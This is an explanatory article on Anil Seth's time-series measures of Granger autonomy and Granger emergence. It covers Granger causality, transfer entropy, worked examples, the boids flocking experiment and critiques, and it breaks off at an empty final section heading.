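# Granger Autonomy and Granger Emergence: Anil Seth's Measures

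## Weak emergence and prediction from the past

Granger autonomy and Granger emergence are two measures computed from time series, which are records of how a system's variables change over time. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, of the University of Sussex, proposed both between 2007 and 2010. Granger autonomy measures how much a system's own past improves a forecast of its future that already uses the past of its surroundings. Granger emergence applies to a whole and its parts, such as a flock and its birds. It combines how much the whole depends on its parts with how much the whole's own past improves a forecast of its future that already uses the parts' past. Both measures build on Granger causality, a method from econometrics that counts X as a cause of Y if X's past improves the forecast of Y.

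Seth first introduced the autonomy measure, in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (2007), a paper for the European Conference on Artificial Life in Lisbon. It was meant to quantify autonomy in the sense of self-determination. A second conference paper, *Measuring emergence via nonlinear Granger causality* (2008), introduced the emergence measure. Seth then combined the two in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), an article for the journal *Artificial Life*. Artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines, relies heavily on both concepts, and Seth developed the measures because he thought "quantitative and easy-to-apply measures" of them were mostly lacking. In *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues review Seth's emergence measure alongside two later theories,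 one by Erik Hoel and one by Fernando Rosas, which they name as the prominent ones of the preceding decade.

### Weak emergence

Seth describes an emergent process as both dependent on its underlying causes and autonomous from them. The philosopher Mark Bedau, who co-edited the volume in which the 2008 paper appeared, had already described emergence in almost the same terms in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He starts from two hallmarks of emergent phenomena: underlying processes constitute and generate them, yet they are somehow autonomous from those processes. A tornado consists only of air and water molecules, but its behavior seems independent of what any one of them is doing.

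Together, the hallmarks seem almost contradictory. If the molecules generate everything the tornado does, it is hard to see how the tornado could be autonomous. In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau compares combining the hallmarks to calling something both transparent and opaque.

Strong emergence is the view that the whole has causal powers of its own, which act on the parts and which nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle. Bedau grants that this is logically possible, but he finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no working science that requires it.

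Bedau's alternative is weak emergence. In a system whose parts change state according to a rule, a large-scale property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), but only by simulation, which means applying the rule again and again. Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Under this rule, a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads outward, producing debris and smaller moving patterns. Bedau knows of no formula for determining whether it will grow for ever, so one has to run the pattern to find out.

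On this account the hallmarks no longer conflict, because they concern different things. The whole depends on its parts for its existence and causal powers, but its autonomy is explanatory, since there is no shortcut from the rule to the result. Bedau insists that this is not due to human ignorance or slow computers, because even an ideal calculator would have to go through the steps.

The definition is hard for an empirical scientist to use. It requires the exact rule that governs the parts, which nobody has for a real flock or a real brain. It also depends on whether there is a shortcut for deriving the whole from the parts, which no recording can settle. Seth replaced derivability with prediction. He asks whether the past of the whole helps to forecast the whole when the forecast already includes the past of the parts, which can be estimated from data.

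Whether a whole's past predicts its future is a different question from whether the whole is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, as the glider in the Game of Life shows. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. After watching a single cycle, an observer can predict that a million steps later, on an empty grid, the glider will be 250,000 cells further along the diagonal. Its past predicts its future perfectly. But this regularity also lets the observer skip simulating the steps in between, so the glider's path does not seem to be weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, nonetheless include gliders with starling flocks among their opening examples of emergence. An account based on prediction picks out wholes that are regular in their own terms, whereas Bedau's picks out wholes that are laborious to derive.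 Although nothing guarantees it, the same whole will often meet both criteria in a complicated system.

### Granger causality

The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested the underlying idea, and the economist Clive Granger gave it a general form in 1969. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* (Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues, 2026) describes Granger's definition as a comparison between two forecasts of a variable. One forecast uses all the available information, and the other omits only the past of the suspected cause. If the first forecast is better, the suspected cause is a cause in Granger's sense.

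In practice one fits two linear regressions. To test whether X Granger-causes Y, first predict Y from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁·Y(t−1) + … + aₚ·Y(t−p) + error

Each step back in time is a lag, so this model has p lags. Then fit a second regression that also contains the past of X:

Y(t) = a₁′·Y(t−1) + … + aₚ′·Y(t−p) + b₁·X(t−1) + … + b_q·X(t−q) + error′

Each regression leaves errors, and the variance of those errors is its residual variance. The Granger causality from X to Y is

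F = ln(residual variance of the first / residual variance of the second)

Suppose X is pure noise with variance 2.0, and Y at each moment equals half the previous value of X plus fresh noise with variance 1.5. Y's past does not help predict Y, so the first regression leaves Y's full variance of 0.25 × 2.0 + 1.5 = 2.0 unexplained. The second regression also uses X's past, so it leaves only the fresh noise, with variance 1.5. Then F = ln(2.0/1.5) = 0.29. If X did not affect Y, the two residual variances would be equal and F would be ln(1) = 0.

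F cannot be negative, because setting the coefficients on X to zero in the second regression makes it fit as well as the first. With finite data, the second regression will nearly always fit slightly better by chance, so a small positive F is weak evidence without a significance test. Such a test can compare the estimate with a chi-squared distribution, which it follows in large samples if the true value is zero.

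Two extensions of Granger causality matter for Seth's measures. The first, conditional Granger causality, adds the past of a further variable Z to both regressions, so that F measures what X adds beyond Y and Z together. The second lets X or Y stand for a group of variables. A flock requires this because it has many birds, and even its centre of mass has several coordinates. Extra predictors become extra terms in the regression, but predicting several variables at once is harder because each has its own residual variance and the residuals may correlate. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, argue for John Geweke's 1982 proposal to replace the residual variance with the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix. They reject adding up the separate variances, partly because the sum does not in general preserve the link between Granger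 causality and information theory.

### Transfer entropy

That link runs through a quantity that Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. Entropy, in information theory, measures uncertainty about a variable. Transfer entropy from X to Y is the reduction in uncertainty about the next state of Y that comes from learning the past of X, when the past of Y is already known:

T = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past and X's past)

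Here H stands for entropy and the bar means "given". The definition has the same structure as Granger's, but it uses uncertainty in place of forecast error and does not assume linear relations or any particular distribution.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that the resemblance is exact in one important case. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian (if they follow a multivariate bell curve), then

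F = 2T

The proof starts from the entropy of a Gaussian variable, ½ ln(2πe × variance), which depends only on the variance. For jointly Gaussian variables, the variance that remains once the past is known is the residual variance of the linear regression. Subtracting one entropy from the other cancels the constants and leaves half the logarithm of the ratio of residual variances. In the example above, adding X's past lowers the uncertainty about Y from 1.766 to 1.622, so T is 0.144, half of 0.288. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; in bits, T would be about 0.21. It also follows that a nonlinear regression would gain nothing for Gaussian data, because the linear one already captures all the dependence.

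Researchers still use the theorem routinely. For example, *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses it to apply a bound on one quantity to the other. In a plain-language summary of their result, Barnett and colleagues stressed that it makes techniques from one framework available in the other.

Later work has mostly translated Seth's measures from regression into information theory. Each measure compares forecasts with and without some variable's past, and this comparison has a counterpart in conditional mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another when a third is already known. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) write both halves of Granger emergence in this form and never mention regression. Barnett and Seth likewise base dynamical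 independence, their later criterion for an emergent whole, on transfer entropy. For Gaussian data, these versions agree with the regression version up to a factor of two, so results about the information versions are relevant to Seth's original measures.

When the data are not Gaussian, a positive Granger causality still implies a positive transfer entropy, but the converse can fail. For example, if Y equals the square of the previous X plus noise, and X is symmetric around zero, then large positive and large negative values of X raise Y equally. The best straight line through the data is flat, so linear Granger causality is zero even though X carries information about Y. Because flocking birds do not follow linear rules, Seth's 2008 paper used a nonlinear version of Granger causality. Transfer entropy can handle nonlinear cases in principle, but it is difficult to estimate. Barnett and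 colleagues warn that the simplest method, sorting the data into bins, often fails to converge on the right value, and they knew of no general significance test comparable to the one for Granger causality.

### What a forecast cannot show about causes

Despite its name, Granger causality does not show that one variable affects another. The earlier example, in which X drives Y and F is 0.29, can be compared with a system in which X has no effect on Y. In this system, a hidden variable Z, which is pure noise with variance 1.0, feeds into X after one step and into Y after two. X and Y each add their own noise, also with variance 1.0. X's past helps to predict Y because each of Z's fluctuations reaches X one step before it reaches Y.

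| | X drives Y | Hidden Z drives both |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance of Y | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Covariance of Y with the previous X | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Granger causality from X to Y | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Change in the next Y if someone raises X by 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If all the noise is Gaussian, the two systems produce X and Y series with exactly the same statistics, so no test could tell them apart from data on X and Y alone, however much there was. Only the last row differs, and filling it in requires intervening in the system to change X. Barnett, Barrett and Seth acknowledged in the opening paragraph of their 2009 paper that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences identifies its physical causes unambiguously. *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* describes a familiar case from brain research, in which two unconnected populations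 of neurons can appear connected because a third feeds both.

Measuring Z would solve the problem here. If both regressions include Z's past, the residual variance is 1.0 with or without X, so the conditional Granger causality is ln(1.0/1.0) = 0. Granger's own definition assumed that variables like Z were included, since it referred to all the information in the universe. Suzuki and colleagues point out that real studies only ever have a subset of that information, and conclude that one has to distinguish Granger causality from true causality.

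Adedayo (2025), in *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbach's Principles*, also treats Granger causality as a predictive criterion that cannot, by itself, distinguish a direct effect from a common cause or an indirect path through a third variable. Adding more variables can also introduce errors. If two independent variables both affect a third, conditioning on the third can create an association between them. Adedayo therefore accepts a link only when it appears both in a pairwise test and in a test that conditions on all the other variables. This removes many false links, but the argument assumes that the data include every relevant variable, and the system with the hidden Z would pass both tests despite violating that assumption.

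Repeating the observation under different conditions does not help much either if the hidden cause stays the same. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) shows that a link's stability across recordings from several environments cannot distinguish a direct Granger relation from stable hidden confounding. Intervening on the link in at least one but fewer than half of the environments does help, because the undisturbed majority then serves as a baseline. Under the paper's linear analysis, a large enough departure from that baseline shows which environments had the intervention and that the link is causal.

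## Granger autonomy: how far a system's own past predicts its future

Granger causality measures how much an outside variable's past improves a forecast that already uses the system's own past. Seth's autonomy measure swaps these roles and measures how much the system's own past improves a forecast that already uses the past of the outside variables.

### Definition

Let X be the system and Z the external variables, such as an animal's surroundings. Barrett and colleagues write the measure as a comparison of two regressions. One predicts X from the past of Z alone:

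X(t) = c₁·Z(t−1) + … + c_r·Z(t−r) + error

The other adds the past of X:

X(t) = c₁′·Z(t−1) + … + c_r′·Z(t−r) + a₁·X(t−1) + … + aₚ·X(t−p) + error′

The Granger autonomy of X with respect to Z is

A = ln(residual variance of the first / residual variance of the second)

If X's past adds nothing to the prediction, the two residual variances are equal and A is 0. It has no upper limit, because the second residual variance can be arbitrarily close to zero.

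A system X can be highly autonomous in Seth's sense and still be under strong outside influence, with a high Granger causality from Z to X. On the logarithmic scale, the total amount that the pasts of X and Z together explain about X equals the amount Z's past explains alone plus the Granger autonomy of X. It also equals the amount X's past explains alone plus the Granger causality from Z to X.

The formula is based on the idea of autonomy as self-determination, meaning that what a system does next depends on its own past and not only on what happens around it. Other technical definitions of autonomy involve bounds or goals, which are not part of Seth's formula. In *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, Bown and Martin (2012) mention the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom a system is autonomous if it can keep certain variables within acceptable bounds, and the computer scientists Michael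 Luck and Mark d'Inverno, who reserve the term for agents whose own motivations generate their goals.

### A worked example

A simple invented system, not one of Seth's, makes it possible to calculate the score exactly:

X(t) = a·X(t−1) + b·Z(t−1) + noise

Z and the noise are independent of each other, neither depends on its own past, and each has variance 1. The number a, which must lie between −1 and 1, sets how much of X's last state carries over to the next, and b sets how strongly Z affects X.

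The second regression knows X(t−1) and Z(t−1), so only the fresh noise remains, with variance 1. For the first regression, it helps to substitute the equation into itself again and again. X then becomes a sum of old pushes from Z and old noise, each shrinking by a factor of a with every step. A regression on all the lags of Z accounts for every push but cannot account for the noise. The variance of the accumulated noise is 1 + a² + a⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1−a²). So

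A = ln(1/(1−a²)) = −ln(1−a²)

With only one lag of Z, the effects of Z's older values also stay in the residual. This raises the residual variance to (1 + a²b²)/(1−a²), which raises the autonomy score.

| a | b | Share of X's variance due to Z | Granger causality from Z to X | Autonomy, all lags of Z | Autonomy, one lag of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
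| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.22 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 96% | 3.26 | 1.02 | 3.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.22 | 3.92 | 4.14 |

Persistence raises a system's Granger autonomy, whatever causes the persistence. Raising the coefficient a from 0.8 to 0.99 nearly quadruples the autonomy of X, though the only change is that the influence of X's past fades more slowly. If a thermostat cancelled every disturbance within one step, the room's temperature would be constant apart from fresh noise, so both a and the autonomy would be 0. In an unheated room whose temperature drifts slowly, a would be near 1 and the autonomy would be high. Ashby's definition would rank the two rooms in the opposite order.

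A strong outside influence does not necessarily lower the score either. When b is 5, Z accounts for 96% of the variance of X, but the autonomy is still 1.02 with all lags included. Both regressions contain Z, so its contribution cancels.

The choice of lags matters most when the outside influence is strong. With a single lag, X appears more autonomous as Z's influence grows, and its autonomy is 3.85 when b is 5. This happens because X's last state depends on earlier values of Z that the one-lag regression omits, so their effect is counted as part of X's autonomy. With twenty lags of Z, the autonomy falls back to 1.02.

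Leaving out an external variable can have the same effect. Suppose X has no memory and equals the previous value of an outside variable W plus noise of variance 1, while W equals 0.9 times its own previous value plus noise of its own, also of variance 1. If the regressions include W, the autonomy of X is 0. If they omit W, X's past helps to predict X because it contains information about W, and the autonomy is 0.92. W is a hidden common cause, as in the previous section, but here it links earlier and later states of X.

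### Predators and prey

In 2007, Seth tested the measure on example time series and on an agent-based model of predators and prey, a simulation in which each animal follows its own rules. He found that evolutionary adaptation can raise Granger autonomy. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, he presents a model of predation as a validation of the measure, and adaptation again raises autonomy. Bown and Martin reviewed his results and thought the scores corresponded well to intuition.

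A higher score after evolution is natural if evolution equips animals with internal states that guide their behaviour. But in the worked example, anything that increases *a* increases the score, including sluggishness. The evolved animals may therefore score higher because they remember more, or only because they change course less often. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at what the evolved animals do. A catalogue entry for the 2010 paper lists MATLAB as the platform and records no available code for the model, so an outsider would probably have to rebuild the model first.

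### Groups and copies

When X is a single variable, the measure can miss autonomy that belongs to a group. Barrett, Barnett and Seth illustrate this with an element that is autonomous with respect to a background Z. Suppose the system also contains an exact duplicate of that element. Once the duplicate counts among the external variables, the original's own past adds nothing to the prediction, because the duplicate's past contains the same information. Neither element is then autonomous on its own, even though the original has not changed.

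They solve this by letting X be a group of variables. The original and its copy together remain autonomous with respect to Z, because the background does not contain their shared past. For groups, the formula uses the determinant of the residuals' covariance matrix, as their version of Granger causality does.

In the worked example, an element with a = 0.8 and no outside influence has an autonomy of 1.02. If the external variables include a copy of the element that differs only by measurement noise of variance 0.01, the element's autonomy falls to about 0.006. The autonomy of the pair is again 1.02. The copy needs a little noise because with a perfect copy the two residuals are identical, so both determinants are zero and their ratio is undefined.

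The determinant also makes the joint score independent of how one describes the group. Replacing the two variables with their sum and difference, or changing the units of one, multiplies both determinants by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The researcher, not the formula, has to decide which variables belong to the system and which to its surroundings, and the duplicated element shows that this decision can reduce the score from its full value to almost nothing.

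### Cars, tape players and hand dryers

Bown and Martin, who study software that composes or improvises music, asked whether a measure such as Seth's could show that a program makes music of its own accord. They used thought experiments about familiar machines to explore the question.

A driverless car may accelerate from 0 to 30 km/h over four seconds while the person in the driver's seat is on the phone. The car's past speed predicts its speed a second later well, and the phone call doesn't help predict it, so the car is autonomous by this test. Over an afternoon, however, the same person tells the car to go to a café, a school, the shops and home, and these commands are a good predictor of where the car will be half an hour later. Bown and Martin no longer regard the car as autonomous once the typed destinations count as part of the environment.

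They contrast the driverless car with an ordinary one, where the driver's actions predict what the car does. Yet the two cars may have similar Granger autonomy, because an ordinary car's speed also persists from one second to the next, and the strength of the driver's influence can cancel out of the formula, as b did above. The cars differ more clearly in the Granger causality from driver to car, which is large for the ordinary car and close to zero, second by second, for the driverless one.

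A tape player can have high Granger autonomy, though hardly anyone would call it autonomous. It plays its recording regardless of any musician who plays along, and anyone who has heard the tape often enough can predict the rest from what has already played. With a perfect model of the tape, the second residual variance would be zero and the Granger autonomy infinite.

Bown and Martin consider two ways to avoid counting a tape player as autonomous. One is to add a rule that a completely predictable system is not autonomous. They doubt that this would be enough, since a tape can hold an enormous variety of material, and such a "cheat" is not necessarily more predictable than a genuine musical agent. The other is to describe the player by different variables: whether it is running, which tape is in it and how loud it is. These determine the sound just as well, but a person sets all of them,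 so the player no longer appears autonomous.

An automatic hand dryer starts when its sensor detects a pair of hands. The sensor replaces the button on a manual dryer, and in both dryers an outside event predicts when the air will start to blow. A measure based on prediction, such as Granger autonomy, therefore does not distinguish between them. This seems right, even though one might think the automatic dryer is more autonomous because it observes its surroundings and acts accordingly.

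Bown and Martin conclude that a number for autonomy means little without an argument for the variables and timescales behind it, and that using knowledge of a system's internal workings is better than treating it as a black box. They suggest giving a program different inputs in the same internal state, and the same input in different states, to build a "portrait" rather than a single score. They also warn against maximising autonomy, because a musician should respond to the other players. Cihon and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, also look inside the system, but they score the code that runs an AI agent for the agent's impact (its actions and environment) and for human oversight. They use "autonomy" to mean what an agent can do and how closely people supervise it, not how well its past predicts its future.

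### Adaptation, memory and internal structure

At about the same time as Seth, the mathematicians and physicists Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a very similar measure, based on information theory, in *Autonomy*. It is the information that a system's previous state gives about its next state when the history of the environment is already known. For jointly Gaussian data and the same lags, Granger autonomy is exactly twice this quantity, for the same reason that Granger causality is twice transfer entropy.

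Bertschinger and colleagues found that the measure works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If it can, the environment's history may contain traces of the system. Suppose X has a = 0.8 and no outside influence, and Z only copies X's previous state. Z has no effect on X, yet it lowers X's Granger autonomy from 1.02 to 0.49, because Z's history contains part of X's past. For a system in full control of its environment, they recommend leaving out the environment's history, which here restores 1.02. If the influence runs both ways, observation alone is not enough to determine which side is responsible for a correlation. They define a causal version of the measure for cases where the causal links are known. Even this version has difficulty with effects that the system and environment produce only in combination, because these cannot be attributed to either one alone.

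Adaptation could lower measured autonomy, because someone who knows the best response to each situation can predict a perfectly adapted system from its environment without considering the system's past. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore require, in a passage that Bown and Martin quote, that an adaptive system be "capable of pursuing different objectives in the same environment". In Seth's simulation, however, measured autonomy rose with adaptation. Both can be true if the effect of adaptation depends on whether good behaviour requires an internal state.

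An experiment with evolved automata supports this reading. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) describes small networks of logic gates, with at most four internal units, that evolved to follow a path on which symbols mark left and right turns. The symbols' meaning was fixed in the easiest version of the task but varied from trial to trial in two harder versions, so there an agent did best by working out the meaning and remembering it. Each version had 50 independent evolutionary runs, and 97 of the 150 resulting agents completed every path.

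Albantakis applied Bertschinger and colleagues' measure to these 97 agents, using the last four states of an agent's sensors to represent the environment. Autonomy was close to 0 bits in the easy task and about 1 bit in the harder ones. All the agents were successful, so adaptation by itself did not raise the score. The extra bit probably represented the agent's memory of what the symbols meant. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, had likewise found that autonomy and memory were closely related in simple systems.

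It is debatable whether such memory should count as self-determination, since the remembered information came from outside. Albantakis points out that the bit might vanish if the calculation included more past sensor states, and that with enough of them the measure may capture only random noise within the system. This happens in the worked example, where X's past adds only a record of its own noise once the regression includes all the lags of Z. Albantakis still opposes discounting memory altogether, because memory makes a system less dependent on its immediate surroundings.

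The experiment also tested whether internal structure matters. Evolution had produced agents that solved the same task with very different wiring. Some had feedback loops between internal units, while in others signals between units ran in only one direction. The observational measure hardly varied among agents that had evolved for the same task, so it reflected the task's demands and very little about how each agent met them. Albantakis then calculated a causal version by setting the agents' sensors to all possible states equally often, instead of using the states they encountered along the path. This version varied considerably among agents that had evolved for the same task, and its correlation with the observational version was 0.70.

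Albantakis concludes that if autonomy depends on a system's underlying mechanisms, two systems that behave identically can differ widely in autonomy. Granger autonomy cannot detect such a difference from recordings of behaviour alone, because identical time series always give identical scores.

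## Granger emergence: a whole that depends on its parts and predicts itself

Granger autonomy compares a system with its surroundings. To measure emergence, Seth replaced the surroundings with the system's own parts. The variable to forecast is now a macro variable, such as a flock's centre of mass, which describes the whole. The micro variables, such as each bird's position, describe the parts.

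### Autonomy and dependence

In the definition that Yuan and colleagues give, a macro variable M is Granger-emergent from a set of micro variables m if and only if both of these hold:

- M is Granger-autonomous with respect to m: M's past improves a forecast of M that already uses the past of the parts.
- m Granger-causes M: the past of the parts improves a forecast of M that already uses M's own past.

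These conditions correspond to the two hallmarks of emergence that Bedau describes. Granger autonomy represents the whole's autonomy from the underlying processes, and Granger causality from the parts represents its dependence on them. The match is looser for dependence. For Bedau, a flock depends on its birds because they make it up at every moment. Granger causality instead measures whether the birds' earlier states help to forecast the flock's later state, and a flock consists of birds even if those states don't help.

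Granger emergence requires M's past and the parts' past each to contribute something to the forecast of M that the regressions cannot get from the other. If either past were enough for a perfect forecast, the other could add nothing. A centre of mass, which can be computed from the birds' positions, can therefore be Granger emergent only if the forecast from the birds' past is imperfect.

### Product or sum

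Yuan and colleagues report that Seth's measure multiplies two quantities:

Granger emergence = (Granger autonomy of M with respect to m) × (average Granger causality from the micro variables to M)

Barnett and Seth, however, write the 2010 measure as the sum of M's autonomy and the transfer entropy from all the parts together to M. The table uses made-up values to show how much the choice between multiplying and adding matters. It uses the same number for dependence in both versions to isolate that effect.

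| Autonomy | Dependence on the parts | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The product is zero whenever one of the conditions fails, so it agrees with the definition. The sum gives 0.3 to a whole whose own past adds nothing to the forecast, and 0.4 to a whole whose parts add nothing, although neither is Granger-emergent. The two versions can also rank wholes differently. The whole in the last row scores lower than the one in the first row under the product but higher under the sum.

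Barnett and Seth's version also measures information instead of residual variance. For Gaussian data, this halves each term, so it halves the sum but would quarter the product, reducing a score of 0.12 to 0.03.

Averaging over the parts can also make the measure fall as the number of parts grows, even if their combined influence stays the same. Suppose M keeps 0.8 of its last value at each step and also receives an input from each of N independent parts, plus noise of variance 1. The parts have no memory, and their inputs get weaker as N grows, so that their combined variance is always 0.5. M's autonomy is then 1.02, as in the earlier example with a = 0.8, and the Granger causality from all the parts together is ln(1.5) = 0.41, whatever N is. But the Granger causality from a single part, when both regressions include the other parts, is ln(1 + 0.5/N).

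| Number of parts | Average Granger causality from one part | Product with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The whole depends on its parts equally in all three cases, yet the score falls by a factor of about 45. Scores for a small flock and a large one therefore cannot be compared without correcting for size. Comparing different settings of the same flock avoids the problem.

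### The flocking experiment

Seth tried the measure on boids, a simulation of flocking that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds devised in the 1980s. Each simulated bird follows three rules, none of which governs the flock as a whole. Cohesion pulls the bird towards the centre of the flock, alignment turns it to fly in the same direction as its neighbours, and separation pushes it away from birds that are too close. Each rule acts as a virtual force whose strength the experimenter can set.

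The centre of mass served as the macro variable and the individual birds as the micro variables. *Measuring emergence via nonlinear Granger causality* used nonlinear regressions. One common way to build a nonlinear regression is to add squares and products of past values to the predictors. The method still compares residual variances in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues report that the Granger emergence of the flock rose when Seth strengthened cohesion. *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence* (2012) describes the same pattern at the extremes, with the measure near zero when the birds move randomly and higher when the swarm moves stably. A measure of emergence should behave this way, since without cohesion there is hardly a flock. But this is a fairly easy test, because nearly everyone already regarded a boids flock as emergent, and Seth chose the macro variable knowing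 what the flock looked like.

Later researchers have repeated the experiment with a different measure, from Rosas's theory. It takes the information that the centre of mass gives about its own future and subtracts the information that each bird gives separately. If the result is positive, the centre counts as emergent. *Greater than the parts* (2021) reports that the centre of mass predicted its own movement better than the individual birds could explain. In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), the flock was emergent by this criterion both when it held together loosely and when strong separation made it chaotic, but the average value was much smaller in the chaotic flock.

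That seems to support Seth's result, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is how the researchers prepared the data. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* replaces each bird's position with its distance from the centre of mass, and then uses the change in that distance from one step to the next. This removes some of the information that the birds' positions share. It also removes the flock's location from the birds' data, because a bird's distance from the centre does not show where the centre is. The centre's own past can then look uniquely informative partly because of this preparation. The same would apply to Granger autonomy computed from such data.

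The other reason is that the criterion can be positive for a system as simple as a group of random walkers, which are particles that move by random steps. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) reports that their centre of mass qualifies as emergent, even though its next position depends only on its previous ones. The paper concludes that a positive value may reflect autonomy rather than a higher-order mechanism, and that its size does not by itself indicate how much emergence there is. So the smaller value for the chaotic flock does not establish that it was less emergent.

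Seth's product, by contrast, is zero for the random walkers, however autonomous their centre appears. Once the centre's past is known, the walkers' past adds nothing to the forecast of the centre, so the Granger causality from parts to whole is zero. If the terms were added instead of multiplied, the centre's apparent autonomy alone could make the result positive.

### From the flock to the bird

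Seth also tested the opposite direction and found that the centre of mass helped to predict individual birds. In the 2008 paper he called this "apparent 'downward causation'", meaning an influence of the whole on its parts. The abstract of *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* omits "apparent" and presents the flock as an illustration of downward causation.

The cohesion rule alone can produce such a result. Suppose four birds are on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres, so their centre is at 15. At each step, every bird moves a tenth of the way towards the centre, plus a small random nudge. The bird at 0 therefore moves 1.5 metres to the right, give or take the nudge. Someone who knows only that bird's past can only guess where the others are. Learning the centre's position improves the forecast, so the centre causes the bird's movement in Granger's sense.

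But the centre is only a summary of where the birds are. Someone who knew all four positions could calculate it and would make the same forecast without treating the flock as a separate thing. The program that runs the simulation does this when it calculates the centre from the birds' positions and then moves each bird.

In the same example, the centre helps to predict every bird, but its Granger emergence, in the product version, is zero. The four pulls are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 metres, which cancel, so only the random nudges move the centre. As with the random walkers, the birds' past adds nothing to a forecast of the centre that already uses the centre's past. Finding that a whole predicts its parts is therefore not evidence that the whole is Granger-emergent. Real boids are more complicated, because alignment and separation also steer them, and their pulls need not cancel.

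Yuan and colleagues point out that Seth did not distinguish downward causation from ordinary Granger causality, since neither is causation in the strict sense. His later remarks suggest that he meant nothing stronger. In *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, a 2021 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that there is "nothing mysterious going on here" when starlings flock, because the birds follow local rules, although it is tempting to think that the flock guides them. He described downward causal power over and above the interactions of the parts as weird and close to magic, much as Bedau had. In the same year, he and Barnett ruled out downward causation, even in the predictive sense, for wholes that are computed from their parts.

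### Consciousness

Seth is interested in emergence largely because of consciousness, which he describes in the 2008 paper as perhaps the hardest scientific problem that involves emergence. He ends the 2010 article by discussing how autonomy, emergence and consciousness are related.

A measure of emergence is attractive because it could replace a vague statement with a testable one. Seth told Carroll that it is "almost trivially true" that consciousness emerges from neural activity, but hard to say what this means and how it helps to explain anything. He agreed with the philosopher David Chalmers that "emergence" should not serve as a magic word that relabels the mystery. He considers Bedau's definition a good starting point, but an all-or-nothing one. He wants a graded measure of how far a large-scale property, such as a global pattern of activity in neurons, emerges from its parts.

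To apply Granger emergence to a brain, researchers would treat recordings of neurons as the micro variables and some large-scale pattern in their activity as the macro variable. Choosing that pattern is a serious obstacle. Anyone watching a flock can see that its centre is worth measuring, but Barnett and Seth note that a recording of many cortical neurons may show no obvious large-scale pattern apart from features such as widespread synchrony.

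A high score would not settle whether a system is conscious. Boids can score well too, and nobody takes this as a sign that the flock is conscious. At most, the measure could show that some brain states involve more emergent activity than others, such as wakefulness more than anaesthesia. Linking that difference to experience would need a separate argument. This fits Seth's general approach of explaining particular properties of consciousness one at a time, in the hope that the larger mystery shrinks as a result.

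### Causation, regression and the choice of variables

Yuan and colleagues credit Seth with the first attempt to quantify emergence through a measure of causality. They object that Granger causality is not a strict measure of causation, and that the result depends on the regression method and on which variables the researcher selects.

Seth had already conceded the point about causation in his 2009 paper with Barnett and Barrett. The criticism is still a reason not to take "downward causation" literally, though the wording of the 2010 abstract encourages that reading.

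The dependence on regression is more damaging. Suppose a part m keeps 0.9 of its last value at each step, plus Gaussian noise, and the whole M is the square of m. As in the earlier example with a squared variable, a linear regression on m's past explains nothing about M. Adding M's own past improves the prediction, and M's autonomy is 1.07. If the regression can also use the square of m, it already contains all the information in M's past, so the autonomy falls to 0 even though the system is the same.

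If Seth's measure is defended as promising only forecasts, which are always relative to a model, then a high score may indicate only that the researcher's model of the parts was too simple. Barnett and Seth come close to accepting this in a footnote, where they say that the 2010 measure relies on a systematic inability to capture the full behaviour of its target. They describe the 2010 definitions as linear, whereas the 2008 paper was explicitly nonlinear. A better regression can remove what the measure is meant to detect.

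Yuan and colleagues object that the measure applies to variables and not to dynamics, the rules by which a system moves from one state to the next. Reading the measure as purely predictive does not answer this objection either. A flock has a centre of mass, a width, an average heading and a total speed, and each could receive a different score. Hoel's theory does compare dynamics at different scales, but as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, it too needs a way of grouping small-scale states into large-scale ones. Researchers must either choose the grouping in advance or search for the one that maximises Hoel's measure, and this search is difficult for large systems. Rosas's practical criterion also requires them to supply the macro variable beforehand.

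## When the whole is computed from its parts

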